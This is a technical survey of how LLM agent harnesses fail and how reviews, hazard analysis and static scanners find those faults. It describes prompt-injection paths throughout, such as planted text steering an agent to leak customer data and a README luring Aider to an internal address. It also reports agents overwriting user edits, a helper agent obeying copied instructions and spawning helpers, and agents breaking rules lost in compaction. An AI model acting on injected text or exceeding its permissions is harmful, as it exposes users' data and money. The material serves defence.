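Large or inherited contexts can also lead to repeated actions. Gemini-CLI sometimes received an empty reply from its model after loading many files, so its developers made the harness retry automatically. In Codex, a helper agent received a copy of the main agent's history along with its own task. It followed the main agent's instructions instead of doing its own task, and tried to start more helpers.

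These counts don't show how often the faults combine. Each report has one trigger and one symptom, so a loop that filled the context and then crashed the agent would appear in only one row of each classification. None of the 11 overflow reports has a retry loop as its symptom, but retries may still have caused some of the overflows. The sample also over-represents problems that people discussed, and silent errors may be missing because nobody noticed them.

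### Does the failure belong to the model or the harness?

Unexpected tool arguments from a model had different effects in different harnesses. LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, because it often passes the programming error straight through. CrewAI displayed an error in 5 of 7 reports. Gemini-CLI, which often returns the error so that the model can try again, went into a retry loop in 13 of 29.

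This is good evidence that the harness helps determine the kind of failure, although the projects also used different models and had different users. It doesn't show that returning errors to the model is a mistake, because users would have had little reason to report cases where the model corrected its arguments on the second try.

Users and developers often disagreed about where a fix belonged. Users proposed a harness change or complained about the harness in 168 of the 255 reports. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 and said the model was responsible in 39. In the rest, they gave no clear answer or didn't take part. Developers blamed the model most often for ignored instructions, doing so in 22 reports and merging a harness fix in 11. For unexpected arguments, they blamed the model in 5 reports and merged a harness fix in 22.

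In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file, and the user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". OpenAI can act on that conclusion because it trains the model. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can only change its harness, switch models or wait for the model to improve.

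For the refund agent, a better model might have stopped after three failed lookups and told the customer about the delay. It might also have written a summary that kept the $100 rule. A better harness would have capped the retries, pinned the rule and refused the payment. The model and the harness both contributed to the failure. In choosing a fix, the shop can favour the approval check on the server because it would still work when the model makes a different mistake.

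### How well the evidence supports each link

The links in the chain rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Link | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retries lengthen the context | Arithmetic, with an example from Gemini-CLI | It applies only if failed attempts stay in the history |
| A longer context triggers compaction | Documented thresholds | Large windows may put the threshold out of reach |
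| Compaction removes a rule | Controlled experiments | Rates vary widely with the model and the summarising prompt |
| An agent without the rule breaks it | Simulations, and Yue's explanation of her incident | Real tools and rules may differ |
| Failures lead to stronger tools | ToolPrivBench | The tools and errors were artificial |
| A poor summary leads to repeated work | The Codex report about omitted edits | That agent waited for its user |

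None of these studies tested the whole chain, from a failed call to an unapproved action. Yue's incident is the closest real case, but it did not include retries, and the role of compaction is her inference.

The expected number of forbidden actions over *n* cases is roughly

*n* × *c* × *l* × *v*,

where *c* is the share of cases that reach compaction, *l* is the chance that the summary loses the rule, and *v* is the chance that the agent then breaks it. In the inbox experiment, *l* was 75 percent and *v* was 37 percent. If 10 of a shop's 1,000 daily cases reached compaction and the same rates applied, the agent would break the rule about three times a day. A retry limit that reduced *c* to one case in 1,000 would bring this down to about two violations a week. The formula leaves out agents that break a rule they still have.

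The shop's real rates could be very different, and *l* may depend on the length of the history. In one of the test sets that Wang and colleagues used, about 90 percent of instructions survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, and fewer survived as the input grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each covered up to ten times as much text.

It is unknown whether a summary is more likely to leave out the rule when the history is full of failed retries than when it is full of useful work. The summary might concentrate on the failure and omit the rule. But 36 nearly identical errors are easy to condense into one sentence, which could leave more room for everything else. An experiment could test this by giving the same model two histories of equal length, one with failed calls and one with ordinary steps, and counting how often the rule appears in the summaries of each.

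## How people review an agent's architecture

An architecture review examines an agent's components, permissions, stored state and control flow to find structural risks. A reviewer of the refund agent could have found the missing approval check, the fragile $100 rule and the endless retries before the agent paid anyone $140. Reviewers can work with a few lists and a diagram, though finding out what the design actually allows often takes longer than judging it.

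### What the reviewer collects

A review needs five inputs. The last column describes the refund agent as first built, with a harness that compacts the history at 90,000 tokens.

| Input | What the reviewer writes down | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | Each tool, its arguments and everything its credential allows | `run_sql` with a read-write account, `send_email` to any address, `issue_refund` for any amount |
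| Data sources | Where the text in the context comes from, and who can write it | The shop's instructions, customers' messages and database rows |
| Stored state | What the harness keeps, where it keeps it and what shortens it | One conversation history |
| Control flow | Each step and the steps that can follow it | Model call, tool call, retry after an error, next customer message |
| Stopping rules | Each limit, what it counts and when the count resets | None that holds whatever the model outputs |

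The reviewer should take these facts from the running system, because documentation describes what somebody intended. PocketOS's founder, for example, thought the company's token could only manage web domains. A reviewer can look up a token's permissions with the service that issued it, and search the agent's files for credentials it wasn't meant to use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams also need to verify who the agent is acting for.

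Reviewers also need to consider carefully which data the agent can trust. Even a row from the shop's own database can bring a stranger's instructions into the context if it includes a delivery note that a customer typed.

The review produces a list of findings, each with the evidence in the design, the likely consequence, a fix and a test that would confirm the problem. Running the test before making the fix is useful because, if the original design passes, either the finding is wrong or the test doesn't reach the fault.

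### Three checks

The reviewer first compares what each tool permits with what the task needs, using the four layers of function, arguments, credential and returned data. For example, `send_email` permits any address, but a refund only requires a message to the customer who asked for it. The reviewer records the extra permission as a finding unless someone can name a task that needs it. If nobody is sure what the work requires, the reviewer could go through the last hundred refunds that employees handled by hand and list the records they opened.

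Next, the reviewer traces each rule to the place where the harness stores it, and records whether the rule survives compaction and whether any code enforces it. The $100 rule is only in the conversation, so compaction can remove it, and the payment server doesn't check it. Other rules may not be written down at all. For example, everyone at the shop may know that the agent shouldn't discuss one customer's order with another.

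For the last check, the reviewer draws a control-flow graph, a diagram with a box for each step and an arrow to every step that can follow it. Each closed path of arrows needs a limit that covers all of it. The refund agent has three such cycles:

- The model calls a tool, and the result goes back to the model.
- A call fails, and the harness sends it again.
- The agent replies, and the customer writes back.

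A cap of 20 model calls per customer message would limit the first cycle. But it wouldn't include the harness's automatic retries, and the count would reset each time the customer replied.

### Tools that are dangerous together

A tool that passes the first check can still be dangerous when combined with another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker can plant an instruction in the text that gets the model to fetch the private data and send it out.

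A single GitHub connector once had all three, as it could read problem reports that anyone could file, access private code and publish proposed changes. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and Willison warns that no supplier can protect users from their own combinations.

A reviewer can find this pattern by labelling each tool for the three abilities, without examining every combination of tools. With twenty tools, that means answering 60 yes-or-no questions rather than checking 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If all three abilities appear anywhere in a session, the agent has the trifecta.

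The refund agent could leak customer data, because customers write the messages it reads, `run_sql` can read everyone's records and `send_email` can reach any address. Restricting the email tool to the customer's own address would still leave the agent's chat replies, which also go to the customer but aren't on the tool list. It is safer to let the agent read only that customer's orders, so that it has nobody else's data to reveal.

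Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade for security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to making changes. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

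- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An email assistant might have all three properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, B by keeping it in a test environment without real data, or C by having a person check each draft before it goes out. If an agent needs all three in one session, Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

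The refund agent needs all three because it receives messages from strangers, reads orders and pays out money. On a strict reading, an employee would have to approve every refund. For refunds up to $100, the shop could argue that a server that checks the order's owner and the price paid is a reliable means of validation.

The rule has known gaps. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent without private data can still do harm if untrusted text can direct its changes. Meta has since relabelled the diagram. The rule also doesn't specify whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory. This matters because the rule applies to one session, while Invicti points out that an instruction in persistent memory can affect every later session that reads it.

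Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve actions without reading them.

Reviewers have no general way to prove that secure tools stay secure in combination, and *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such proofs as an open theoretical problem. Even a complete list of tools may not be enough to judge whether an agent is safe. *LatentTriad* (2026) tests detection methods on 690 pairs of cases, one harmless and one an attack. Both cases in a pair use the same three add-on packages and differ only in the task and the working files, so a reviewer who inspected only the packages would have to give both the same verdict.

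### Starting from components or from losses

In threat modelling, reviewers go through a system part by part and list what could go wrong with each. A common method, STRIDE, sorts threats into six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the payment tool, a reviewer would ask whether someone could pose as another customer, alter a recorded price or approve a refund without leaving a trace.

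The choice of method affects what the reviewer finds. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses MAESTRO, a framework that examines agents and their interactions, to list 48 threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. STRIDE instead examines components and data flows. In five runs, a language-model tool that applied STRIDE to the same protocol without seeing the list recovered 32 of the 48 threats fully or partly. The two methods therefore overlap only partly, but the comparison does not show which is better because the list came from MAESTRO.

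Hazard analysis starts from outcomes the organisation can't accept and works backwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a version that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains how it applies to AI systems. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

1. List the losses and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One loss is money paid to the wrong person, and one hazard is a payment request that nobody has checked.
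2. Draw who or what controls each part, including the feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step usually considers four ways an action can be unsafe. For the action "issue a refund", they might give these results:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't act | A customer who received a broken kettle as a gift gets no money, because the order is in another person's account |
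| The agent acts when it shouldn't | It pays $140 without approval |
| The agent acts too early or too late | It pays before the warehouse has checked the serial number |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps paying $40 until a confirmation arrives |

A reviewer who looked only for attackers would probably miss the unpaid gift recipient. A list of component faults could easily omit the repeated payment, because every part may be working as intended.

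*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard analysis to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the reason. If only the user writes to the calendar, this agent lacks property A (processing untrusted input) and so satisfies the Rule of Two, yet it still leaks private data.

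Doshi and colleagues begin by identifying the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value prompt notice of changes. A privacy breach or a late notice would therefore be a loss. To prevent these losses, the researchers require that emails leave out private details and that every attendee hear about a change. Banning all emails would meet the first requirement but violate the second.

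They then turn the requirements into rules that code outside the agent can enforce. The rules have four tiers, which would also suit the refund agent:

| Tier | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Block | A refund larger than the price paid |
| Require | One email to the customer after each refund |
| Allow | Looking up the customer's own order |
| Confirm | A refund above $100 |

Doshi and colleagues checked their approach only on a formal model of the calendar agent and had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules in a real agent.

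Hazard analysis is laborious. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) says the main limit on STPA's use is the labour it requires, rather than doubts about its value, and has a language model do the analysis under a set of checks. The results of hazard analysis also depend on expert opinion, so they can vary between analysts, as *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges. For a small agent, it may be enough to trace three or four of the worst losses and use STRIDE for the parts that strangers can reach.

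### Published lists as checklists

A published list can remind a reviewer of risks they wouldn't have thought of. OWASP has one list for LLM applications and another for agents. According to Invicti, the first covers a model that is a component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts, with tools and memory. An agent that uses tools needs both. The lists match the four checks unevenly:

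| Check | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Tools against the task | Excessive agency | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Where rules are stored | No direct match | Memory and context poisoning |
| Limits on cycles | Unbounded consumption | Cascading failures, in part |
| Combinations | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | Agent goal hijack |

The categories match lost rules least well. Poisoning means someone puts harmful text into the agent's memory, but compaction can remove a rule without an attacker. A reviewer who followed only the category names might never check for lost rules.

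The categories are more useful for a review than the rankings. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave practitioners' votes three times the weight of incident data in the 2026 LLM list because they consider it a consensus product that a single noisy year of incidents shouldn't override. Incident data can still move an entry when it differs widely from the votes. Misinformation, for example, was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

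Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to teams' efforts to prevent them. That is plausible, but the number could also be low because injections rarely cause serious harm. Either way, the ranking reflects concern across the whole field, so unbounded consumption, which ranks sixth, could still be the worst problem for an agent whose calls cost $3.30 each.

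Official guidance covers more of an agent's working life. On 1 May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice, as CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) arranges its recommendations by stage: design, development, deployment and operation. Several of them convert directly into review questions:

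- Does the system check permission at every call, or only when it starts?
- Who decides when a person must approve an action, the designer or the agent?
- Can the agent change its own privileges?
- Does anything interrupt a task that runs too long?

One scenario in the guidance resembles the refund agent. A company adds an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and checks the component's access only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the saved permission to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources.

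The agencies recommend threat modelling with the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They also recommend STPA, because they think analysing each component separately is not enough for agents. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that pays out money, unless the shop counts small refunds as low-risk.

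The guidance doesn't specifically address rules lost in compaction. Its closest recommendation is to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before the agent acts. The agencies warn that the existing lists may miss attacks unique to agents. Formal standards were also at an early stage in 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the US standards body started work in February by asking for comments on agent security, identity and authorisation.

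### The completed review of the refund agent

For the refund agent as first built, the checks lead to six findings, with the most severe first:

| Finding | Where it shows in the design | Severity | Fix | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read, change or delete any customer's records | `run_sql` accepts any query and has a read-write credential | Critical | Use `get_order`, a read-only credential and the session's customer identity | Request a stranger's order, then attempt a write with the tool's credential. Both must fail |
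| A customer can get other people's data | Customers' messages, `run_sql` and `send_email` share a session | Critical | Limit reads to the customer's orders, and let the server fill in the email address | Call `send_email` with a stranger's address. The server must refuse |
| The agent can pay any amount without approval | `issue_refund` has no limits, and the $100 rule is only in the conversation | High | Check the owner, price and approval on the server | Request $140 without approval, then $70 twice. The server must refuse the $140 and the second $70 |
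| The shop can pay one refund several times | The retry path leads back to the payment, with no idempotency key | High | Use one key for each claim | Drop the confirmation of a test payment. The customer must receive the money once |
| A failed call can repeat for ever | The retry cycle has no limit | Medium | Allow three attempts and $1 per case | Make a tool fail every time. The run must end with a handover to an employee |
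| A summary can drop an employee's instruction | Instructions from a session exist only in the history | Medium | Record refund holds on the order | Set a hold, force compaction and request the refund. The server must refuse |

The tests send each bad call directly to the server or create the fault on purpose. A test that instead planted an instruction in a complaint would pass if the model ignored it, even though another wording or another model might produce the harmful call.

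Reviewers rank faults by how much harm they can do, whether the shop can reverse that harm and how easily someone can trigger them. Database access comes first because one bad query can affect every customer. This access also undermines the server's price check, since the agent could alter the recorded price.

Leaked data ranks above wrong payments because the shop may recover money, but it can't take back an address once a stranger has seen it. An unapproved refund comes next. It affects one order at a time, but the original design doesn't limit the amount.

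Duplicate payments rank above endless retries because each repeat costs more. Paying for the kettle again costs $40, while another model call with 50,000 tokens of history costs about three cents if the history is fully cached. Endless retries would rank higher for an agent that calls expensive services, such as the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in cloud charges.

Lost instructions rank last only because the server's approval check enforces the $100 rule. Without that check, compaction could lead directly to an unapproved refund and would deserve the same severity.

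The shop can make these fixes in a different order. A retry limit takes a few lines of code, so a developer could add it on the first day while a colleague replaces `run_sql`. But the agent shouldn't talk to customers until `run_sql` is gone.

### Do reviews prevent failures?

The evidence is mostly indirect. At Replit, PocketOS and Cline, the access that made the harm possible existed before the incident, so a reviewer could have found it. But people already know what went wrong in these cases, so the cases don't show how many reviewers would have noticed the fault, or how many agents with similar faults never cause trouble.

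A better test would compare agents that had been reviewed with similar ones that had not, and count their failures over several months. No such comparison seems to have been published. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers on building agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation. Testing received the most research and requirements the least, although a reviewer can't check whether a tool fits its task until someone has stated what the task requires.

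The evidence is better for individual fixes than for the review as a whole. A database that grants only read access will reject a deletion, and pinned rules reduced violations to zero in Chen's simulations. A review is meant to find the places that need such fixes, but it is not known how reliably people do that.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, raises a more basic objection in an interview with ReversingLabs. He argues that people can inspect and approve ordinary software because it is fixed, but an agent generates its behaviour anew on each run, and nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and adapting to them. He is right about behaviour, but a review mainly approves limits, such as what a credential gives access to or how much a case may cost, and these stay the same from run to run unless somebody changes them.

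People may change an agent after it has been reviewed, and tools are probably the easiest part to change. Suppose an internal agent reads company data and sends reports, but receives text only from employees. It satisfies the Rule of Two until someone connects a web-search tool, which gives it untrusted input as well. Some tools also load new packages while they run, so the code may differ from what the reviewer read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Each addition then needs approval, and the reviewer can first recheck the agent's combination of capabilities.

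A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the tools stay the same. Ge and colleagues note that changes to models, prompts or interfaces can affect behaviour that a team had already accepted. A different model might write poorer summaries or retry more often after errors. The server would still refuse an unapproved $140 refund, but the team would need to test compaction again.

Permission drift can be harder to notice. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool gains all the purchasing agent's access. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity. The agencies recommend logging every privilege change and auditing for drift. For the refund agent,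 the shop could compare the database account's current permissions with the reviewed list every night, and stop the agent if it finds a permission nobody approved.

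## How programs check an agent's design automatically

Programs can check an agent's code after every change, which a human reviewer can't do. One method, static analysis, examines code or configuration without running it and already catches many ordinary security bugs. In 2026 researchers published several tools that apply it to agents.

### Why ordinary scanners miss these faults

Two widely used scanners are Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, and CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that engineers can query. They work best when one function visibly calls another. In an agent, the most important calls often don't appear in the code. This program lets a support agent pass refund requests to a second agent:

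```python
@function_tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)

refund_agent = Agent(name="Refunds", tools=[issue_refund])
support_agent = Agent(name="Support", handoffs=[refund_agent])

Runner.run_sync(support_agent, customer_message)
```

No line of this code calls `issue_refund` or passes the customer's message to it. The framework does both at run time, after the support agent hands the conversation to the refund agent and the refund agent's model generates a call to the tool. A scanner without rules for `tools` and `handoffs` would treat the function and the two agents as unconnected.

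*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar program, in which an agent that searches the web can hand over to one that sends emails. The agents share a session, so text from a web page could also reach the email agent through memory. A setting on the email tool requires approval for every message. Ordinary analysis can miss the handoff, the shared memory and the approval rule. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) adds that plugins, tool wrappers and remote MCP tools can also hide such connections.

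*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established scanners found only 14 to 25 percent of the flaws in its benchmark of agent software, because their rules mainly cover web and backend code. The paper's remedy is to add rules for agent code to the same scanners.

### How IAL-Scan finds a loop without a limit

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, released in July 2026, to find loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective bound. One loop it found is in an open-source virtual assistant from NVIDIA. In simplified form, the code is:

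```python
while True:
    result = model.invoke(messages)
    if not result.tool_calls and not result.content:
        messages = messages + [("user", "Respond with a real output.")]
    else:
        return result
```

If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again. A model that kept returning nothing would keep the loop going, with a longer prompt each time. IAL-Scan analyses such code in six steps:

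1. It reads the project's Python files and records loops, model and tool calls, changes to stored state, exits and limits. It uses one format for eight frameworks, so it can treat a `while` statement and a LangGraph edge as two ways of controlling a loop. Here it records the `while` loop, the model call and the growing list of messages.
2. It joins these facts into a graph, whose arrows stand for function calls, tool calls, handoffs, retries and workflow steps.
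3. It looks for cycles, which are groups of nodes where a path leads from each node to every other. It keeps a cycle if the agent can enter it and if it contains costly calls or growing state. It drops harmless types, such as loops that download a list page by page.
4. It identifies what determines whether the cycle continues, such as fixed code, a tool result or an exception. In the NVIDIA case, it is the model's output.
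5. It tests whether a limit covers the whole cycle. The `return` statement doesn't count as a limit, because the program reaches it only if the model writes something. A cap on workflow steps wouldn't help either if the entire loop ran within one step.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews the ambiguous candidates. It can only remove them, and it has to give a reason that the code supports, such as a limit that the earlier steps missed.

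### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, with 33 million lines of Python in total. The first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model's review reduced them to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers checked each alert by hand, and they confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects:

| What can repeat without a limit | Failures |
|---|---|
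| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 |

The retry loop in a project called LiteRAG is typical. It asks a model for a plan until it can parse the answer, discards any parsing error, and starts again if it rejects the plan. The loop has no cap on attempts, no timeout and no budget. In 19 of the 68 failures, the loop also adds to the history, so it could fill the context window as well as run up costs.

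The six false alarms were real loops whose limits the tool had missed. For example, one agent relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations, and two workflows kept their counters outside the loop.

Reviewers counted a loop here as a confirmed failure if they found no adequate limit on it in the code, whether or not they had seen it run out of control. Like other uncapped retries, NVIDIA's loop does little harm if empty replies are rare. It becomes expensive if the model returns nothing every time, for example because of a fault in the service that runs it.

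### How much each part contributes

To find out which parts of IAL-Scan matter, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and scanned the 264 projects again:

| Version | Candidates before the model's review | Confirmed failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tool | 340 | 68 | 6 |
| No knowledge of frameworks | 910 | 61 | 215 |
| No test for costly calls or growing state | 1,453 | 62 | 25 |
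| No test of whether a limit covers the loop | 365 | 60 | 10 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 62 | 41 |
| No review by a model | 340 | 68 | 272 |

Framework knowledge and the model's review clearly prevent false alarms. The reduced versions that kept the review found between 60 and 62 of the confirmed failures, and their shortfall against the complete tool could be chance. In three runs of the complete tool, the static steps produced the same 340 candidates each time, but after the model's review the tool covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

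The choice of reviewing model also matters. With GPT-5.4-mini, the tool raised 136 alerts but covered only 41 of the confirmed failures. A company checking its own agent could skip the model's review and have a developer read every candidate, since projects with any candidates had an average of only 1.3.

Hou and colleagues also gave the task to a coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, with three minutes for each project. Its 140 alerts covered 50 of the 68 failures. It timed out or failed on 75 projects and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. GPT-5.5 on its own, reading a limited selection of files one by one, covered 23 of the failures.

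This comparison favours IAL-Scan because it includes only the 68 confirmed failures that IAL-Scan itself found. IAL-Scan could not miss any of them, and new failures found by the other methods did not count. The researchers also checked 239 places that only the other methods had flagged, and found seven more failures. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures, and Codex found at most 57. The comparison left out the 6,285 projects where IAL-Scan had no candidates, so the tool's overall miss rate is unknown.

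### Tracing what tools can reach

AgentFlow, a program by Wang and colleagues, is more relevant to over-permissive tools. It builds a graph of a project's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. It then flags an agent if text from a prompt can influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool.

AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 projects. The researchers checked 100 of its reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but AgentFlow had overrated the danger of the operation it led to, such as a read-only database query. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no alert, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed.

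A path to a powerful tool isn't always a fault. An email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email. AgentFlow can show a reviewer that the refund agent can reach `run_sql`, but the code doesn't specify that a refund requires reading only one order, so someone still has to compare the tool with the task.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that checks configuration files as well as code. The program looks for passwords and keys left in files, MCP settings that give a tool access to too much of the file system, and model-written text that reaches a dangerous operation. It can also connect to a running MCP server and inspect the descriptions of its tools without calling them.

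Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A problem inside a tool function starts at 0.90, since a model may supply the input, and a problem in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the code appears to make the input safe, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, and it hides any finding below 0.30. It would probably flag `run_sql`, which passes the model's text straight to the database. But Agent Audit counts a check of the input's type as a safety measure, so if a developer added a line confirming that the query is text, the score would fall to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. On these numbers alone, Agent Audit would hide the finding, although the model could still write any query.

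On a benchmark of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Of the general scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, which scans Python, found 11, though Bandit's published results account for only 37 of the flaws. Neither scanner analyses MCP configurations, which contained ten of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues built both Agent Audit and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour the types of flaw the tool was designed to find.

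### Checking a workflow as a graph

Some frameworks have developers define an agent's steps and the transitions between them in advance. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, extract this graph from four frameworks and run six checks:

- A path leads from the start to every exit.
- A path leads from every step the agent can reach to some exit.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
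- Every transition out of a routing step has a condition.
- The workflow includes a human approval step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

The approval check passes if the graph has an approval step anywhere, even on an unrelated path. A stricter version deletes every approval step and tests whether a path still leads to a sensitive tool. If one does, the agent can reach that tool without a person's approval. For the refund agent, this version would raise a false alarm, because the shop allows refunds up to $100 without approval and the graph doesn't contain amounts.

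Agentproof can also check the order of steps, such as whether a review follows every drafted email. In one workflow, this check found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not exposed.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 small workflows that they wrote to include typical mistakes. It found structural defects in five, and ten had no approval step. These results show that the checks work on known mistakes, but they don't measure how common those mistakes are. In LangGraph, the tool recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would misclassify a step called `employee_approval` as a model call and would apparently accept `humanize_reply` as an approval.

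Agentproof checks whether an agent can leave a loop, but not whether anything forces it to leave. It flagged a brainstorming workflow in which agents took turns with no path to the exit. It would pass a workflow in which a reviewer could keep rejecting drafts forever, because accepting a draft would lead to an exit.

*Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) applies similar checks while a designer is still assembling the workflow. The designer chooses blocks such as "assess", "plan" and "enforce", and the software checks the connections between them against 12 rules. One rule requires strong actions, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires that a banned user can still reach the appeals process. The equivalent for a shop would be to require that customers can reach an employee if the agent refuses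 their refund.

The software found every expected violation in 48 workflows, half of them flawed, and in 168 rearranged versions. The researchers created the flaws by breaking their own rules. As they acknowledge, the perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover the flaws in real workflows. The method also forbids cycles within a run, so a designer couldn't use it to draw or check the refund agent's retry loop.

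Flandre and colleagues also compared ten commercial and open-source platforms. Four, including Anthropic's Claude SDK and Microsoft's AutoGen, had no built-in way to check a workflow before deployment.

### What a proof guarantees

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, takes a more mathematical approach to stopping. Liu translates an agent's configuration file into a lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing computation. In this language, **fix**<sub>n</sub> stands for a loop of at most *n* rounds:

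**fix**<sub>0</sub> *e* *v* → *v*

**fix**<sub>n</sub> *e* *v* → *e* (λ*x*. **fix**<sub>n−1</sub> *e* *x*) *v*

Here *e* is the work done in one round and *v* is the current state. Each round can start another, with the limit reduced by one. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns *v*. Liu proves that such a loop ends within *n* rounds if every model call and tool call ends. A call can hang, so the agent still needs a time limit.

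Liu derives lint rules, which are automatic checks for likely mistakes, from the calculus. One rule reports an error if the loop has no way to finish and no other stopping mechanism. A soundness theorem states that whenever the tool reports an error, the configuration has a defect as the calculus defines it. The theorem doesn't cover configurations that pass, which may still have defects.

Even the errors the tool reports can be false alarms. It reported at least one error in 786 of 835 configurations from GitHub, but when Liu checked a sample of 50 errors by hand, only 27 (54 percent) were real. In the other 23, the "missing" instruction or setting was in the project's Python code or in an environment variable. These false alarms don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the translated configuration file.

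When the tool also analyzed the Python code, it eliminated 22 of the 23 false alarms, which raised its precision to 96 percent. Its precision was 100 percent in a larger sample of 175, although for one framework Liu relied on general knowledge of how it works instead of inspecting each file. The tool found no stopping mechanism in 88 configurations, which is the most important result for endless loops.

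Under a second theorem, an agent costs at most *n* times the price of its most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 rounds at $0.01 cost at most $0.20. But a round can include both a model call and a tool call, and Liu counts two calls per round in tests, which doubles the limit. When an agent's context keeps growing, its last model call is usually the most expensive. The refund agent's last call in a 20-step run sends 34,500 tokens, so the limit is 690,000 input tokens, but the run uses 405,000.

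*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes proofs about the content of a workflow. They show that each step receives what it needs from earlier steps, assuming that every model call achieves its stated result. If one of those results were "the summary keeps every rule", the proof would not detect a rule lost during compaction.

### Turning a suspected risk into a test

A scanner may report a weakness that nobody can reach in practice, so *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent to check. It first builds a graph of the agent's parts, known weaknesses and existing safeguards. It then searches for paths from something an outsider can influence, such as a project file, to a sensitive operation. A language model writes a realistic conversation that should lead the agent along that path, and AgentLens checks whether the run breaks a security rule.

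In one test, a project's README file presented an internal cloud address as a source of documentation, and the task asked Aider, a coding agent, to fetch it. Aider asks the user to confirm before it opens a link, but it didn't check whether the address was internal, and it sent the request. An attacker would still have needed the user's confirmation, which the false description made more likely.

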